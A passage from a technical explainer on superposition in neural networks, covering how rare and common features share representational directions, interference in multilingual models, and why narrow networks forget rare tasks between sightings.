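p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6 < I₂p₂/3, or p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂).

The rare feature's frequency cancels because both losses occur only on inputs that contain the rare feature, so making it rarer shrinks both by the same factor. The comparison depends instead on how often the common feature is also active. If errors on both features count equally, sharing gives the lower loss unless the common feature is always active. If errors on the common feature count ten times as much, sharing gives the lower loss only when the common feature's frequency is below 2/11, or about 18%.

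The table compares all the arrangements that use the neuron. In its numerical example, the common feature appears in 10% of inputs and the rare one in 0.1%, and both have importance 1.

| Weights (common, rare) | Loss | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): rare feature dropped | I₂p₂/3 | 0.00033 |
| (0, 1): common feature dropped | I₁p₁/3 | 0.033 |
| (1, −1): opposite directions | p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6 | 0.000033 |
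| (1, 1): same direction | (I₂p₁ + I₁p₂)/3 | 0.034 |

Under the linear entry test, the rare feature in this example would need a hundred times its current utility to be represented. With a ReLU, storing it cuts the loss to a tenth, but the reduction is only 0.0003 because it is still proportional to p₂. We can use the cancellation to find the best arrangement, but such a small reduction in loss may give training only a very weak signal.

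The result agrees with a calculation by Shi and colleagues for features that are either on or off and have equal frequency p. Dropping one feature adds p to the loss, and storing both in opposite directions adds 2p², so sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 1/2. With unequal frequencies, the same argument favors sharing when p₁ < I₂/(I₁ + I₂), and p₂ cancels again. This threshold is half the earlier one because two features that are both fully on always interfere at full strength.

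A bias weakens the cancellation slightly. It lets the network output the rare feature's average, p₂/2, instead of 0, which reduces the loss from dropping the feature to I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4). The opposite pair, still without a bias, then has a lower loss than dropping the feature when p₁ < I₂(2 − 1.5p₂)/(I₁ + I₂). If the rare feature is active 0.1% of the time, the bias lowers this threshold by less than a tenth of a percent.

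When there are several dimensions, the formula also determines which feature a rare one should share a direction with. Pairing it with feature j adds a loss proportional to pⱼ(Iⱼ + I₂), so the best partner is one that is seldom active and not very important. In the linear model, the rare feature also takes the occupied direction with the lowest utility, but it has to replace the feature that was using it.

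### Overlap in the same direction

The last row of the table, where the two features point in the same direction, is very different from the one above it. Both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, so every appearance of the common feature produces a false reading of the rare one. This adds I₂p₁/3 to the loss, more than the I₂p₂/3 that ignoring the rare feature would add. In the example, it adds a hundred times as much. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also treats positive dot products as the harmful kind of interference.

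*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network must detect that the other is not. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the network must distinguish this from one feature being active at double strength. Functions like the ReLU handle alternating interference well because it only requires separating high readings from low ones.

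If both features have frequency p, the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, alternating interference is roughly proportional to p, and simultaneous interference is roughly proportional to p². *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* concludes that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether networks use superposition, because only it shrinks relative to the benefit as features become rarer. Phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" can't occur in the same place, so they never interfere simultaneously and are well suited to sharing a direction.

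The argument changes when the frequencies are unequal. The common feature appears without the rare one at a rate of about p₁, both appear together at a rate of p₁p₂, and the benefit of storing the rare feature is proportional to p₂. Relative to that benefit, simultaneous interference is of order p₁, while alternating interference is of order p₁/p₂ and grows without limit as the rare feature becomes rarer. In the example, these ratios are 0.1 and 100. A rare feature can therefore share a direction with a much more common one only if the network removes nearly all the alternating interference. Giving the two features opposite signs along that direction and applying a ReLU does this, but a network can't arrange every pair of features this way.

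### Five features in a plane

In a regular pentagon, each feature has a dot product of about +0.31 with each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 with each of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative interference, but the positive interference remains unless a bias cancels it, so the frequency of a rare feature matters again.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. They kept four features active in 5% of inputs and varied the frequency of the fifth. The directions of the other four moved away from the fifth when it was more common than they were, and closer to it when it was rarer. Once the fifth feature's frequency fell to around 2%, about 2.5 times lower than the others, arranging the five directions in a pentagon was no longer best. The best networks stored the four common features as two perpendicular pairs, with the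 features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and gave the rare feature a weight of zero.

Unlike in the two-feature case, the rare feature's frequency matters here because the pentagon also adds error on inputs that don't contain the rare feature. Without a bias, a feature with value x produces false readings of 0.31x in its two neighbours. The squared errors add up to 0.19x², about a fifth of the error from not storing the feature at all. With two pairs of opposites, a common feature that appears alone causes no false readings. Storing the rare feature in a pentagon therefore makes the common features interfere with one another. How often they interfere depends on their own frequencies, while the benefit of storing the rare feature shrinks as it becomes rarer, until it no longer outweighs the added error.

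The network can delay that point by using negative biases and bending the pentagon, which is presumably why the rare feature survived until it was 2.5 times rarer than the others. If we ignore both adjustments and any collisions between active features, we would expect the network to drop the feature almost as soon as it became less common than the others.

The exact threshold is specific to this small model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry comes partly from the set-up.

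### Why the curvature can miss a better arrangement

Elhage and colleagues had to train each of these networks several times and keep the one with the lowest loss, because gradient descent often stopped at a worse arrangement. When they also plotted the runs they had discarded, the pentagons lay on one loss curve and the double pairs on another. The two curves cross at the frequency where the best arrangement changes.

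At that crossing, each shape can sit in its own valley, with the loss rising in every direction from the bottom. As the rare feature becomes rarer, the double pairs' valley becomes the deeper one, but the pentagon's valley can remain a valley. A curvature test at the pentagon examines only small changes to the weights, so it can't detect that a distant arrangement now has a lower loss.

In the linear model, the local test was enough, because if the first small tilt raises the loss, so does the whole rotation.

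With a ReLU, that can fail even for two features in one dimension. Keep the common feature's weight at 1 and move the rare feature's weight from 0 to −1, writing it as −t. For small t, the loss changes by approximately

(p₂/3) · [p₁I₁ − 2(1 − p₁)I₂] · t²

(This calculation isn't in the paper either.) The first term in the brackets is the damage to the common feature's output when both features are active. The second is the gain from inputs that contain only the rare feature, which the network now reads as t²x₂ instead of 0. The curvature along this path is negative only if

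p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + 2I₂).

This condition is stricter than the one for complete sharing to lower the loss, p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂). If p₁ lies between the two thresholds, a small step towards sharing raises the loss even though complete sharing would lower it.

Suppose both features have importance 1 and the common one is active in 80% of inputs. The loss starts at 0.333p₂ with the rare feature ignored, rises to about 0.337p₂ near t = 0.3, and then falls to 0.267p₂ at t = 1. The curvature at the start is positive, so a test there would exclude the rare feature, even though the best of these arrangements includes it.

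The gap between the thresholds is narrow when the common feature is seldom active. If the common feature is ten times as important as the rare one, the thresholds are 16.7% and 18.2%. The calculation also follows only a single path. Without a bias, giving the rare feature a very small positive weight lowers the loss slightly, because the common feature then provides a rough estimate of the rare one's average. A bias can provide that estimate instead.

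### How capacity is divided among many features

Scherlis and colleagues give a general rule for dividing capacity, measured in fractions of a dimension, among features. For each feature, one can ask how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, there is a threshold τ such that:

- for a feature with capacity between 0 and 1, this marginal gain equals τ
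- for an ignored feature, the gain is at most τ, even at capacity 0
- for a feature with a full dimension, the gain is at least τ, even at capacity 1

When the loss is at its minimum, all partly stored features have the same marginal gain. If one had a higher marginal gain than another, moving some capacity to it would lower the loss. In the special case of the linear model, a feature's marginal gain is always its utility πλ, however much capacity it already has. Each feature therefore has capacity 0 or 1 unless utilities are tied.

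Scherlis and colleagues work out how a network divides its dimensions among features when it has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than inputs. The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature xᵢ. They measure sparsity by the kurtosis k, which is the average of x⁴ for features with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. When k is above 3, the network ignores a feature if vᵢ is below 2τ/(k − 1), gives it part of a dimension if vᵢ is between that value and a threshold τ, and gives it a full dimension if vᵢ is above τ. When k is 3 or less, features don't share dimensions.

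For example, a feature that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise follows a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 30. The range for sharing then runs from about 0.07τ to τ, so features can differ in importance by a factor of more than 14 and still share dimensions. But a feature that is important enough relative to the others gets its own dimension at any level of sparsity. With six features and three neurons, it needs to be 2.5 times as important as the others.

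All the features in this model have the same distribution, so the formula covers features that differ in importance but not in how rare they are. The general rule also assumes that some set of directions exists for every allowed division of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues show that when a network uses all its capacity, the features fall into blocks and interfere only with others in the same block. The capacities within each block must add up to a whole number, which leaves a lot of freedom to adjust individual capacities in a large block but less in a small one.

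The pentagon is one block of five features with a total capacity of 2, and each pair of opposites is a block of two with a total of 1. Capacity can't move gradually from a feature in a pair to a feature in another block while the blocks stay separate, so either the allocation has to jump or the blocks have to merge.

### Surplus features in an attention head

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the toy model and found a different kind of sharing. An attention head is a component of a language model that scores how strongly one token (a word or part of a word) should draw on another. It computes the score by multiplying the two tokens' representations by a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate comparisons. Each comparison measures each token's representation along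 one direction, called a singular vector, then multiplies the two measurements together and scales the product by a strength, called the singular value. A head of dimension H has at most H comparisons.

Franco and colleagues trained the head to give a target score whenever one token contained a feature and the other contained its partner. When the head had enough dimensions, it usually used a separate comparison for each pair of features. It learned the pairs with the highest target scores first.

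A preliminary experiment used a head reduced to five dimensions and between five and ten pairs, with target scores that fell steadily from one pair to the next. The pairs with the highest targets still had their own comparisons, while all the pairs with the lowest targets shared the comparison with the smallest singular value. The result was the same with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs.

As in the linear model, the weakest direction is the one that is reassigned, but here several features share it. This sharing is also less precise than giving two features opposite signs along one direction and reading them through a ReLU, because the head can't distinguish pairs that share a comparison and may match a feature from one pair with the partner from another.

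The ranking in this experiment followed target score, and every feature was equally frequent. In a separate test with enough room for every pair, Franco and colleagues lowered the frequency of all features together. The singular vectors lined up with the features down to a frequency of about 4%. Below that, the pairs appeared too rarely for the head to learn them.

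## What if the rare and common tasks need related features?

In the linear model, no two tasks share any part of a feature, but real tasks usually do. For instance, Spanish and Catalan have much of their vocabulary in common, so a network that has learned one already has some of what it needs for the other.

### A rare feature at 45 degrees

Huang and colleagues' formulas for the loss and its gradient do not require the features to be perpendicular. The example below, which is not in their paper, applies the formulas to overlapping features.

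Take a network of width 1. The common task has one feature with utility 0.9, the rare task has one with utility 0.1, and their directions are 45 degrees apart. The values of the two features then have a correlation of cos 45°, or about 0.71. If the network's single direction has turned by an angle θ from the common feature towards the rare one, the loss is

L(θ) = 0.9 sin²θ + 0.1 sin²(45° − θ)

and its slope is

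0.9 sin 2θ − 0.1 sin(90° − 2θ).

At θ = 0 the slope is −0.1, so the average gradient turns the direction towards the rare feature from the first step. If the features were perpendicular, the slope at θ = 0 would be zero.

The curvature at θ = 0 is +1.8. In the entry test for perpendicular features, a positive value keeps the rare feature out, but here it only limits how far the direction turns. The two pulls balance where tan 2θ = 1/9, at about 3.2 degrees. At that angle, the network captures 55.5% of the rare task's signal and loses 0.3% of the common task's signal.

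Most of that 55.5% comes from the overlap, because the common direction captures half of the rare signal before it turns. The table shows the same calculation for other angles.

| Angle between the features | Rare signal captured before turning | Turn | Rare signal captured after turning | Common signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 60° | 25% | 2.9° | 29.5% | 0.26% |
| 45° | 50% | 3.2° | 55.5% | 0.31% |
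| 30° | 75% | 2.6° | 78.8% | 0.21% |
| 15° | 93.3% | 1.5° | 94.5% | 0.06% |

A network of width 1 has only one number to give to both decoders, so its output for the rare task is always a fixed multiple of its output for the common task. Where the two tasks call for similar answers, this works well. Where they differ, the network gives what is nearly the common task's answer. At 45 degrees, its output for the rare task has the wrong sign on about 23% of inputs. (For normally distributed values, that share is the angle between the learned direction and the rare feature, 41.8 degrees, divided by 180.)

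A second direction in the same plane would correct these errors, but it would lower the loss by only 0.047, compared with 0.1 for a perpendicular rare feature, because the first direction already captures part of the rare feature.

Suppose the common task has another feature, perpendicular to both of these, with utility 0.08. A network of width 2 uses its second direction for that feature, since 0.08 is more than 0.047, and the rare task stays at 55.5%. If the rare feature were unrelated, with utility 0.1, the network would use its second direction to capture it completely. So relatedness raises the rare task from 0% to 55.5% at width 1 but lowers it from 100% to 55.5% at width 2. At width 3, the network has room for all three features, so relatedness makes no difference.

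### Words that occur together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied related features in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. Each word is a known feature, and the words are correlated as they are in real text. They trained the autoencoder from the toy models of superposition, with its ReLU and bias, to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and rebuild it.

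Interference from other words would only be noise if the features were independent, but it can carry information when they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues call this informative interference "constructive interference".

Suppose, for example, that two words always appear together and the network has one dimension. If both words have the weight 1/√2, then when they appear, each output receives 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The same arrangement was one of the worst in the toy model with independent features.

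Sharing directions this way also keeps the weights small. The squared weights in the example add up to 1, while storing the two words in opposite directions at full length would take a total of 2. In general, a linear network of width m that makes the best use of correlations has squared weights that add up to m. A network that gives each of 10,000 words a direction of length one and filters the interference with a ReLU needs a total of about 10,000. Prieto and colleagues therefore expected constructive interference in narrow networks and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

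Their experiments are consistent with this. At width 200, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but returned with weight decay.

Correlations can also arrange features' directions in a circle. Each month appears more often with neighbouring months than with distant ones, so January appears with December and February more often than with August. In a network of width 1,000, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto the two dimensions in which they varied most. The directions of "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually appear with. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, meaning that it explained 98% of their variance.

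These shapes depend on the network's width. In a test with 12 artificial "months", the network arranged them in a circle at widths below 6 and in opposite pairs from 6 to 10. At width 12, each month had its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia networks, the months became perpendicular at a width where the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still shared directions in an ordered pattern. More frequent features get their own directions at smaller widths, as one would expect if which features get them depends on utility.

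### When the neighbours supply the answer

The word "Beatles" is too rare in this data to get a direction that is nearly its own. If the input contains only that word, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, though, R² is above 0.5 for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames, because other words in the passage add to the output. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contain it.

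The network also has to avoid outputting "Beatles" whenever a passage is about similar music. A negative bias and the ReLU remove signals below a threshold, and the signal from the context exceeds that threshold only when the word is also present.

The drawback is that the network can fail to reconstruct a word in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues show this with "mbar", a unit of air pressure. In every validation passage containing "mbar", related terms such as "barometric" improved its reconstruction, but the network could not reconstruct it when it appeared among unrelated words. This failure would barely affect results on a test set drawn from the same text, since few passages would use "mbar" that way.

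A rare word can also have a sensible position among its neighbours without being well represented. Prieto and colleagues selected the words with an R² below 0.3 and found that they still clustered by meaning. At width 200, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network only partly reconstructed many of them. They describe such a position as a best guess based on the surrounding features. In the linear example too, the learned direction is closer to the rare feature than expected by chance, but 44.5% of the rare signal is missing.

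Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that language models must share directions in a similar way. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its representation has dimensions, so they expect the best arrangement to build each token's direction from attributes that many tokens share. A rare country name could then reuse the direction for "being a country". To find the direction specific to France, they first subtract the average over all country names. A rare token could not borrow this country-specific part from other tokens. Their experiments look for such directions in language models but do not examine how the directions depend on a word's frequency.

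The Wikipedia networks are much simpler than a language model, but Prieto and colleagues also found the same clusters and the circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. This transformer had two layers and was trained to list the words it had seen so far. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter interference.

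### Lack of room or structure in the data

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs when a model packs unrelated features together to save space. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" rarely appear in the same text, so a model can use the same dimensions for both with little harm to its performance. Structural interference occurs when the overlap reflects a relationship between the features. For example, the days of the week share a subspace because their order matters.

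Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the third axis. A list of five vectors does not make this grouping obvious, and a table of their dot products hides it if the features are in a jumbled order. Ivanov and colleagues instead use the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ + …

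F is a sum over the features, so their order has no effect. It has the same form as the matrix M in the linear model, but with the learned directions instead of the tasks' features, and without the utilities. In the example, F stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector along the coin axis by 2. A set of directions that F stretches by the same factor is an eigenspace, and the factor is its eigenvalue.

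For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate how its squared length divides among the eigenspaces. The parts of two features that lie in different eigenspaces cannot interfere, because the eigenspaces are perpendicular. A feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it takes up, is its squared length divided by the average eigenvalue of the eigenspaces it occupies. Each hand-game feature has a capacity of 1/(3/2) = 2/3 and each coin feature has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities of all the features add up to three, the number of available dimensions.

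Their main experiment trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, at 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity, with two runs per setting. In every model, the features' capacities added up to almost exactly the width. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum equals the width exactly, each feature must lie in a single eigenspace, so the features separate into blocks like those Scherlis and colleagues described. The trained models came close to this, although in the sparsest settings a few features were spread over many eigenspaces.

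The features in this sweep were independent and equally important, so none of the overlap could reflect structure in the data. One can't distinguish the two kinds of interference from the frame operator F alone. Three unrelated features that have to share a plane form the same triangle as "rock", "paper" and "scissors", and F is the same in both cases. To find the reason for an overlap, one also has to look at the data or at what the network does with the features. Ivanov and colleagues say they have confirmed the full use of capacity only in toy models.

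Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches the way they occur together. The circle of months does match. But it disappeared once the network had enough dimensions, so the overlap needed both a correlation and a shortage of dimensions. Neither was involved in a third case, where a network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock arranged them in a circle, even though no two of them were correlated in the data. The network was calculating with sines and cosines, which form a circle when plotted. A rare task that needs the same calculation could benefit from such a structure however wide the network is.

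### What happens to languages with little data

Languages can be used to test this question on a large scale because they naturally differ in how much training text they have and how closely they are related. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how one language affects another, they trained a model on equal amounts of both and compared it with a model trained on the target language alone. A score of zero means the bilingual model needed exactly twice as much text to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helped nor hurt.

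Related languages often helped each other, as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese did, or Swedish and Norwegian. A shared writing system mattered more than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so even with a shared script the average effect was slightly harmful. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with all the other languages. The effects often went in one direction only, and over all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. (Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.)

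They also fitted a formula for the loss as the number of languages grows. To serve four times as many languages just as well, a model needs to be about 1.4 times as large and to train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The model has to be larger because the languages compete for capacity, and it needs less text per language because the languages have things in common. All the languages in a mixture had equal shares in these experiments, so the results show the effect of relatedness but not of rarity.

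*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on the same mathematics problems in 15 languages. The performance gap between languages with much and little training text was smaller in larger models, but size helped little or not at all with languages whose structure was very different from that of the common ones. This fits the idea that a larger model helps most when a rare language can build on a common one. It fits less well with the linear model, in which enough width gives every feature a direction, whether or not it is related to others.

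*DEPART* (2026) found that the best predictor of a language's accuracy was how closely its representations matched those of English. Accuracy was 6–9 points higher for each standard deviation of increase in this alignment. Overlap with the most common language therefore seems to help on average, though this correlation doesn't show whether alignment causes accuracy or good training produces both.

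The benefits are also uneven. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which languages with little data gained as models covered more languages, while languages with plenty of data sometimes got worse. Models for a single family of related languages often did better than models for a mixture of families. *Interference Matrix* (2025) found that, among 83 languages, those with little data suffered more from interference and were also more likely to harm others. The linear example predicts that the rare task suffers more, but not that it harms the common task, which loses only 0.3% of its signal. *Interference Matrix* also found, as Longpre and colleagues did, that interference followed script more closely than language family.

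### Rare variants of a common task

A model should be most likely to give the common task's answer on the rare task when the two tasks are nearly the same. For example, a dialect and its standard language agree on most sentences, so a model that ignores the dialect still does well on average but fails on the sentences where they differ.

*Translation as a Decision Space* (2026) used a single multilingual model to translate into a dialect with little training data, and compared three methods. The method that translated into English first often flattened emotionally marked constructions and sometimes changed the meaning. The examples come from the sentences on which the three methods disagreed most, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are. A model whose representation of the dialect lies too close to the standard language might make similar errors, but the experiment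 didn't test this, because the step through English was part of its design.

*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) compared the sentiment that models assign to Bengali text with the sentiment they assign to its English equivalent, using both colloquial Cholito and formal Sadhu Bengali. The match was worse for Sadhu, which the paper attributes to the models' focus on modern, frequent vocabulary. One model, XLM-T, was much less sensitive to the difference, probably because its training text was more varied. The two varieties are equally related for every model, so if that explanation is right, more varied training data can protect a rare variant when relatedness alone does not.

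## Why do small networks lose rare tasks between sightings?

Examples of a rare task arrive with gaps between them, and during a gap the network trains only on the common tasks. In the main mixture that Huang and colleagues used, most random batches would contain no example of the rarest task. They argue that in a narrow network, the training steps during a gap undo what the network learned from the last rare examples, so it has to relearn the task almost from scratch when the next ones arrive. They call this an update-and-forget loop. The utility ranking does not capture this loop because it describes the best encoder for the whole mixture and does not depend on the order of the examples.

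### How hard the common tasks push

The limit on the common tasks' gradient depends on their residual. If a common feature has utility μ and the encoder captures a share p of it, the residual is

δ = Σ μ(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all the common features. Theorem 4 in Huang and colleagues' paper states that the size of the common tasks' gradient on the encoder is at most

2√(μ₁δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility among the common features. The proof writes the gradient as a product. One factor is the common signal outside the encoder's subspace, which has size √δ, and the other is the common signal inside it, which can't exceed √μ₁. When nothing remains outside, the product is zero and the common tasks stop moving the encoder.

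Corollary 5 relates the common-task gradient to the encoder's width N. The best encoder of width N for the common tasks alone leaves a residual equal to the summed utilities of the common features after the first N. Once N is large enough to bring this sum below a chosen value ε, there is an encoder whose residual is at most ε and whose common-task gradient is at most 2√(μ₁ε). In the earlier worked example, the common task has five features with utilities from 0.9 down to 0.05625. At width 1, the smallest possible residual is 0.84 and the corresponding limit on the gradient is 1.74. These fall to 0.056 and 0.45 at width 4, and both are zero at width 5.

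These limits can be far above the actual gradient, which is zero at the best common-only encoder even at width 1, so a large residual doesn't prove that the common task is pushing on the encoder. The important quantity for a rare feature is how hard the common task pushes back once an occupied direction has tilted towards that feature. For a tilt of θ, the push is μ sin 2θ, where μ is the utility of the feature that occupied the direction. If the weakest occupied direction tilts by 10 degrees, the push is 0.31 at width 1 and 0.019 at width 5, about sixteen times weaker.

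Huang and colleagues compared the residual with the captured signal in trained networks of different widths. They counted the three most frequent tasks, which supplied at least 80% of the examples, as common. The theory gives a threshold equal to the residual that the best common-only encoder leaves at the rare task's critical width. When the residual was above this threshold, the representation held no more of the rarest task than a random one would, but below it the captured share rose steeply to almost 100%. The threshold was lower in more uneven mixtures, as predicted. But the wider networks had both smaller residuals and more directions, so this comparison can't show that a small residual itself allows the network to represent the rare task.

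### One neuron and two tasks

The smallest example of forgetting has one neuron and two perpendicular features, one common and one rare, each with λ = 1. The neuron points at an angle θ from the common feature towards the rare one. With the best decoders, the common task's loss is sin²θ and the rare task's loss is cos²θ.

The slope of sin²θ is sin 2θ, so a training step of size η changes the angle from θ to θ − η sin 2θ on the common task and to θ + η sin 2θ on the rare task. On average, these steps turn the neuron towards the more frequent task, as the entry test predicts.

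Now suppose that a rare example has just produced a small tilt θ₀, and that G common examples follow. For small angles, sin 2θ is about 2θ, so each common step multiplies the angle by 1 − 2η. After the gap, the angle is

θ ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ₀ ≈ e^(−2ηG) θ₀.

With η = 0.01, 100 common steps leave about 13% of the tilt. The tilt decays exponentially with the length of the gap, so 200 steps leave less than 2%.

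Huang and colleagues also simulated a version in which the common task appeared 90% of the time and a gate set how much each neuron contributed. The common task dominated when there was only one neuron, but with two, each neuron specialised in one task, and the rare task's alignment rose to nearly 1 and stayed there.

### How width slows the decay

A second neuron removes the conflict in that example, but most networks are neither this narrow nor wide enough to have idle directions. The formula extends to the cases in between. (This extension is not in the paper.)

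Suppose the rare feature has tilted the weakest occupied direction, and the common feature there has strength λ instead of 1. The common task then loses λ sin²θ, and a common step multiplies a small angle by 1 − 2ηλ. After G common steps, the remaining share of the tilt is about

e^(−2ηλG).

A wider network has already stored the stronger common features, so its weakest one has a smaller λ and the tilt decays more slowly. The table shows how much of the tilt remains when η = 0.1.

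| λ of the weakest occupied common feature | Tilt left after 100 common steps | Tilt left after 1,000 common steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8% | practically none |
| 1/32 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1/256 | 92% | 46% |
| 0 (idle direction) | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that every step in the gap trains the task that the weakest feature belongs to. If the steps average over several common tasks, that task's pull is weighted by its frequency, and the feature's utility replaces λ.

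Whether the network eventually learns the rare task also depends on how much each sighting adds. Suppose the rare feature has λ = 1, so one rare step multiplies a small tilt by 1 + 2η, or 1.2, and that 100 common steps follow. If the weakest common feature has λ = 1/256, the tilt ends the cycle 11% larger than it began. If that feature has λ = 1/8 instead, the tilt shrinks to a tenth of its initial size.

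For small steps, the tilt grows from one cycle to the next if the rare feature's λ is more than G times that of the weakest common feature. Because the common task is G times as frequent as the rare one, this condition means that the rare feature has the higher utility, which is also the entry test in the linear model. Below the critical width, the network forgets the rare task as training returns it to the best encoder, and a better memory for recent examples would not change which encoder is best.

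### Withholding a rare task

To test the effect of gaps, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task from training for G steps and then gave all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's total frequency was the same for every G. They used gaps from 64 to 1,280 steps and network widths of 32, 96, 128, 192 and 256. Of the 512 examples in that batch, about 20 would come from the rare task after a gap of 64 steps and almost 400 after a gap of 1,280.

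At every width, longer gaps left less of the rare task in the final representation, and the decline was much steeper in the narrow networks. With a gap of 1,280 steps, the small networks' representation of the rare task rose briefly after each injection and then fell back to almost zero. The large networks kept enough of each gain for the next injection to add to it. The gaps had little effect on the signal from the frequent tasks. Huang and colleagues report these results as curves and heatmaps and don't give a single decay rate to compare with the formula.

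A repeat of the experiment used mixtures in which the rarest task was also the most complex. A medium-width network learned that task only when the gaps between sightings were short, and the narrowest networks never learned it.

According to the utility ranking, the critical width for the rarest task in the main mixture is roughly 100 to 114, depending on how many features each task has. Networks of width 32 and 96 are therefore too narrow to keep the task however short the gap between sightings, so their forgetting is expected. The effect of the gap is more informative at widths of 128 and above, where the best encoder has room for the task.

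Forgetting may not be the only reason long gaps hurt these wider networks. Even in the simple formula, concentrating the examples reduces the total gain slightly, because ten separate gains of 2% compound to 22%, while one gain of 20% is just 20%. Huang and colleagues also trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, and capped the size of every gradient. A batch with 400 rare examples may therefore move the weights much less than 20 times as far as a batch with 20.

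### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, an older explanation of why networks miss rare features, concerns features that occur together in the same examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. In the class it considers, every example contains one feature and only some also contain a second, and the frequent feature slows learning of the infrequent one.

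The cause is the loss function. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which hardly changes once the network is confident of the right answer. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class. This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067 at m = 5. So once the frequent feature has raised the margin to 5, the gradient for learning the example's other features is little more than 1% of its initial size.

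Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined the idea. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that share examples, in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. The proof also assumes two classes and a small penalty on large weights.

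They illustrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden neurons to classify points in a plane. When separating the classes required a curved boundary, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary was enough, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost completely. Longer training, dropout, a different optimizer and a different architecture did not change this. Penalizing the size of the network's outputs, instead of using the usual penalty on the weights, restored the curved boundary because it stops the margin from growing so large that the vertical coordinate no longer matters.

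Huang and colleagues cite gradient starvation to explain why a model fails to learn infrequent tasks, but it fits their own mixtures poorly because each rare example has a loss that no common feature can reduce. In the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, features that never share an example do not affect one another. Starvation also occurs in the limit of infinite width, so adding neurons does not prevent it. The update-and-forget loop, by contrast, requires a shortage of directions. It also occurs with squared error, where confidence does not make an example's gradient vanish.

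### Must the rare feature be present in common examples?

In the linear model, a training step on the common task erases part of the rare feature because that feature is also active in the common examples, where it acts as noise that training removes. If the feature were absent from those examples, a shared direction tilted slightly toward it would cause no error on the common task.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives when forgetting occurs in networks that learn tasks one after another. In its toy model, each feature is stored as a vector, and a set of weights called a probe computes the answer from the sum of the active vectors. If a new task never activates an old feature, the gradient on that feature's vector is exactly zero. Forgetting is worst when the new task activates old features but uses them differently. An old feature that is active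 but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk, since nothing in that task rewards keeping it.

This suggests a correction to the decay formula (again not in either paper). Let s be the average squared value of the rare feature in common examples, and suppose that it is uncorrelated with the common feature. The remaining share of the tilt is then about

e^(−2ηλsG).

In the linear model, s = 1, and a network with λ = 1/8 and η = 0.1 keeps about 8% of the tilt over 100 common steps. If the rare feature is almost always zero in common examples, so that s = 0.01, the same network keeps about 98%. Narrow networks could therefore lose a rare task much more slowly if its features hardly ever occur in common examples. For instance, they would forget a rare chemical name more slowly than a rare use of common words.

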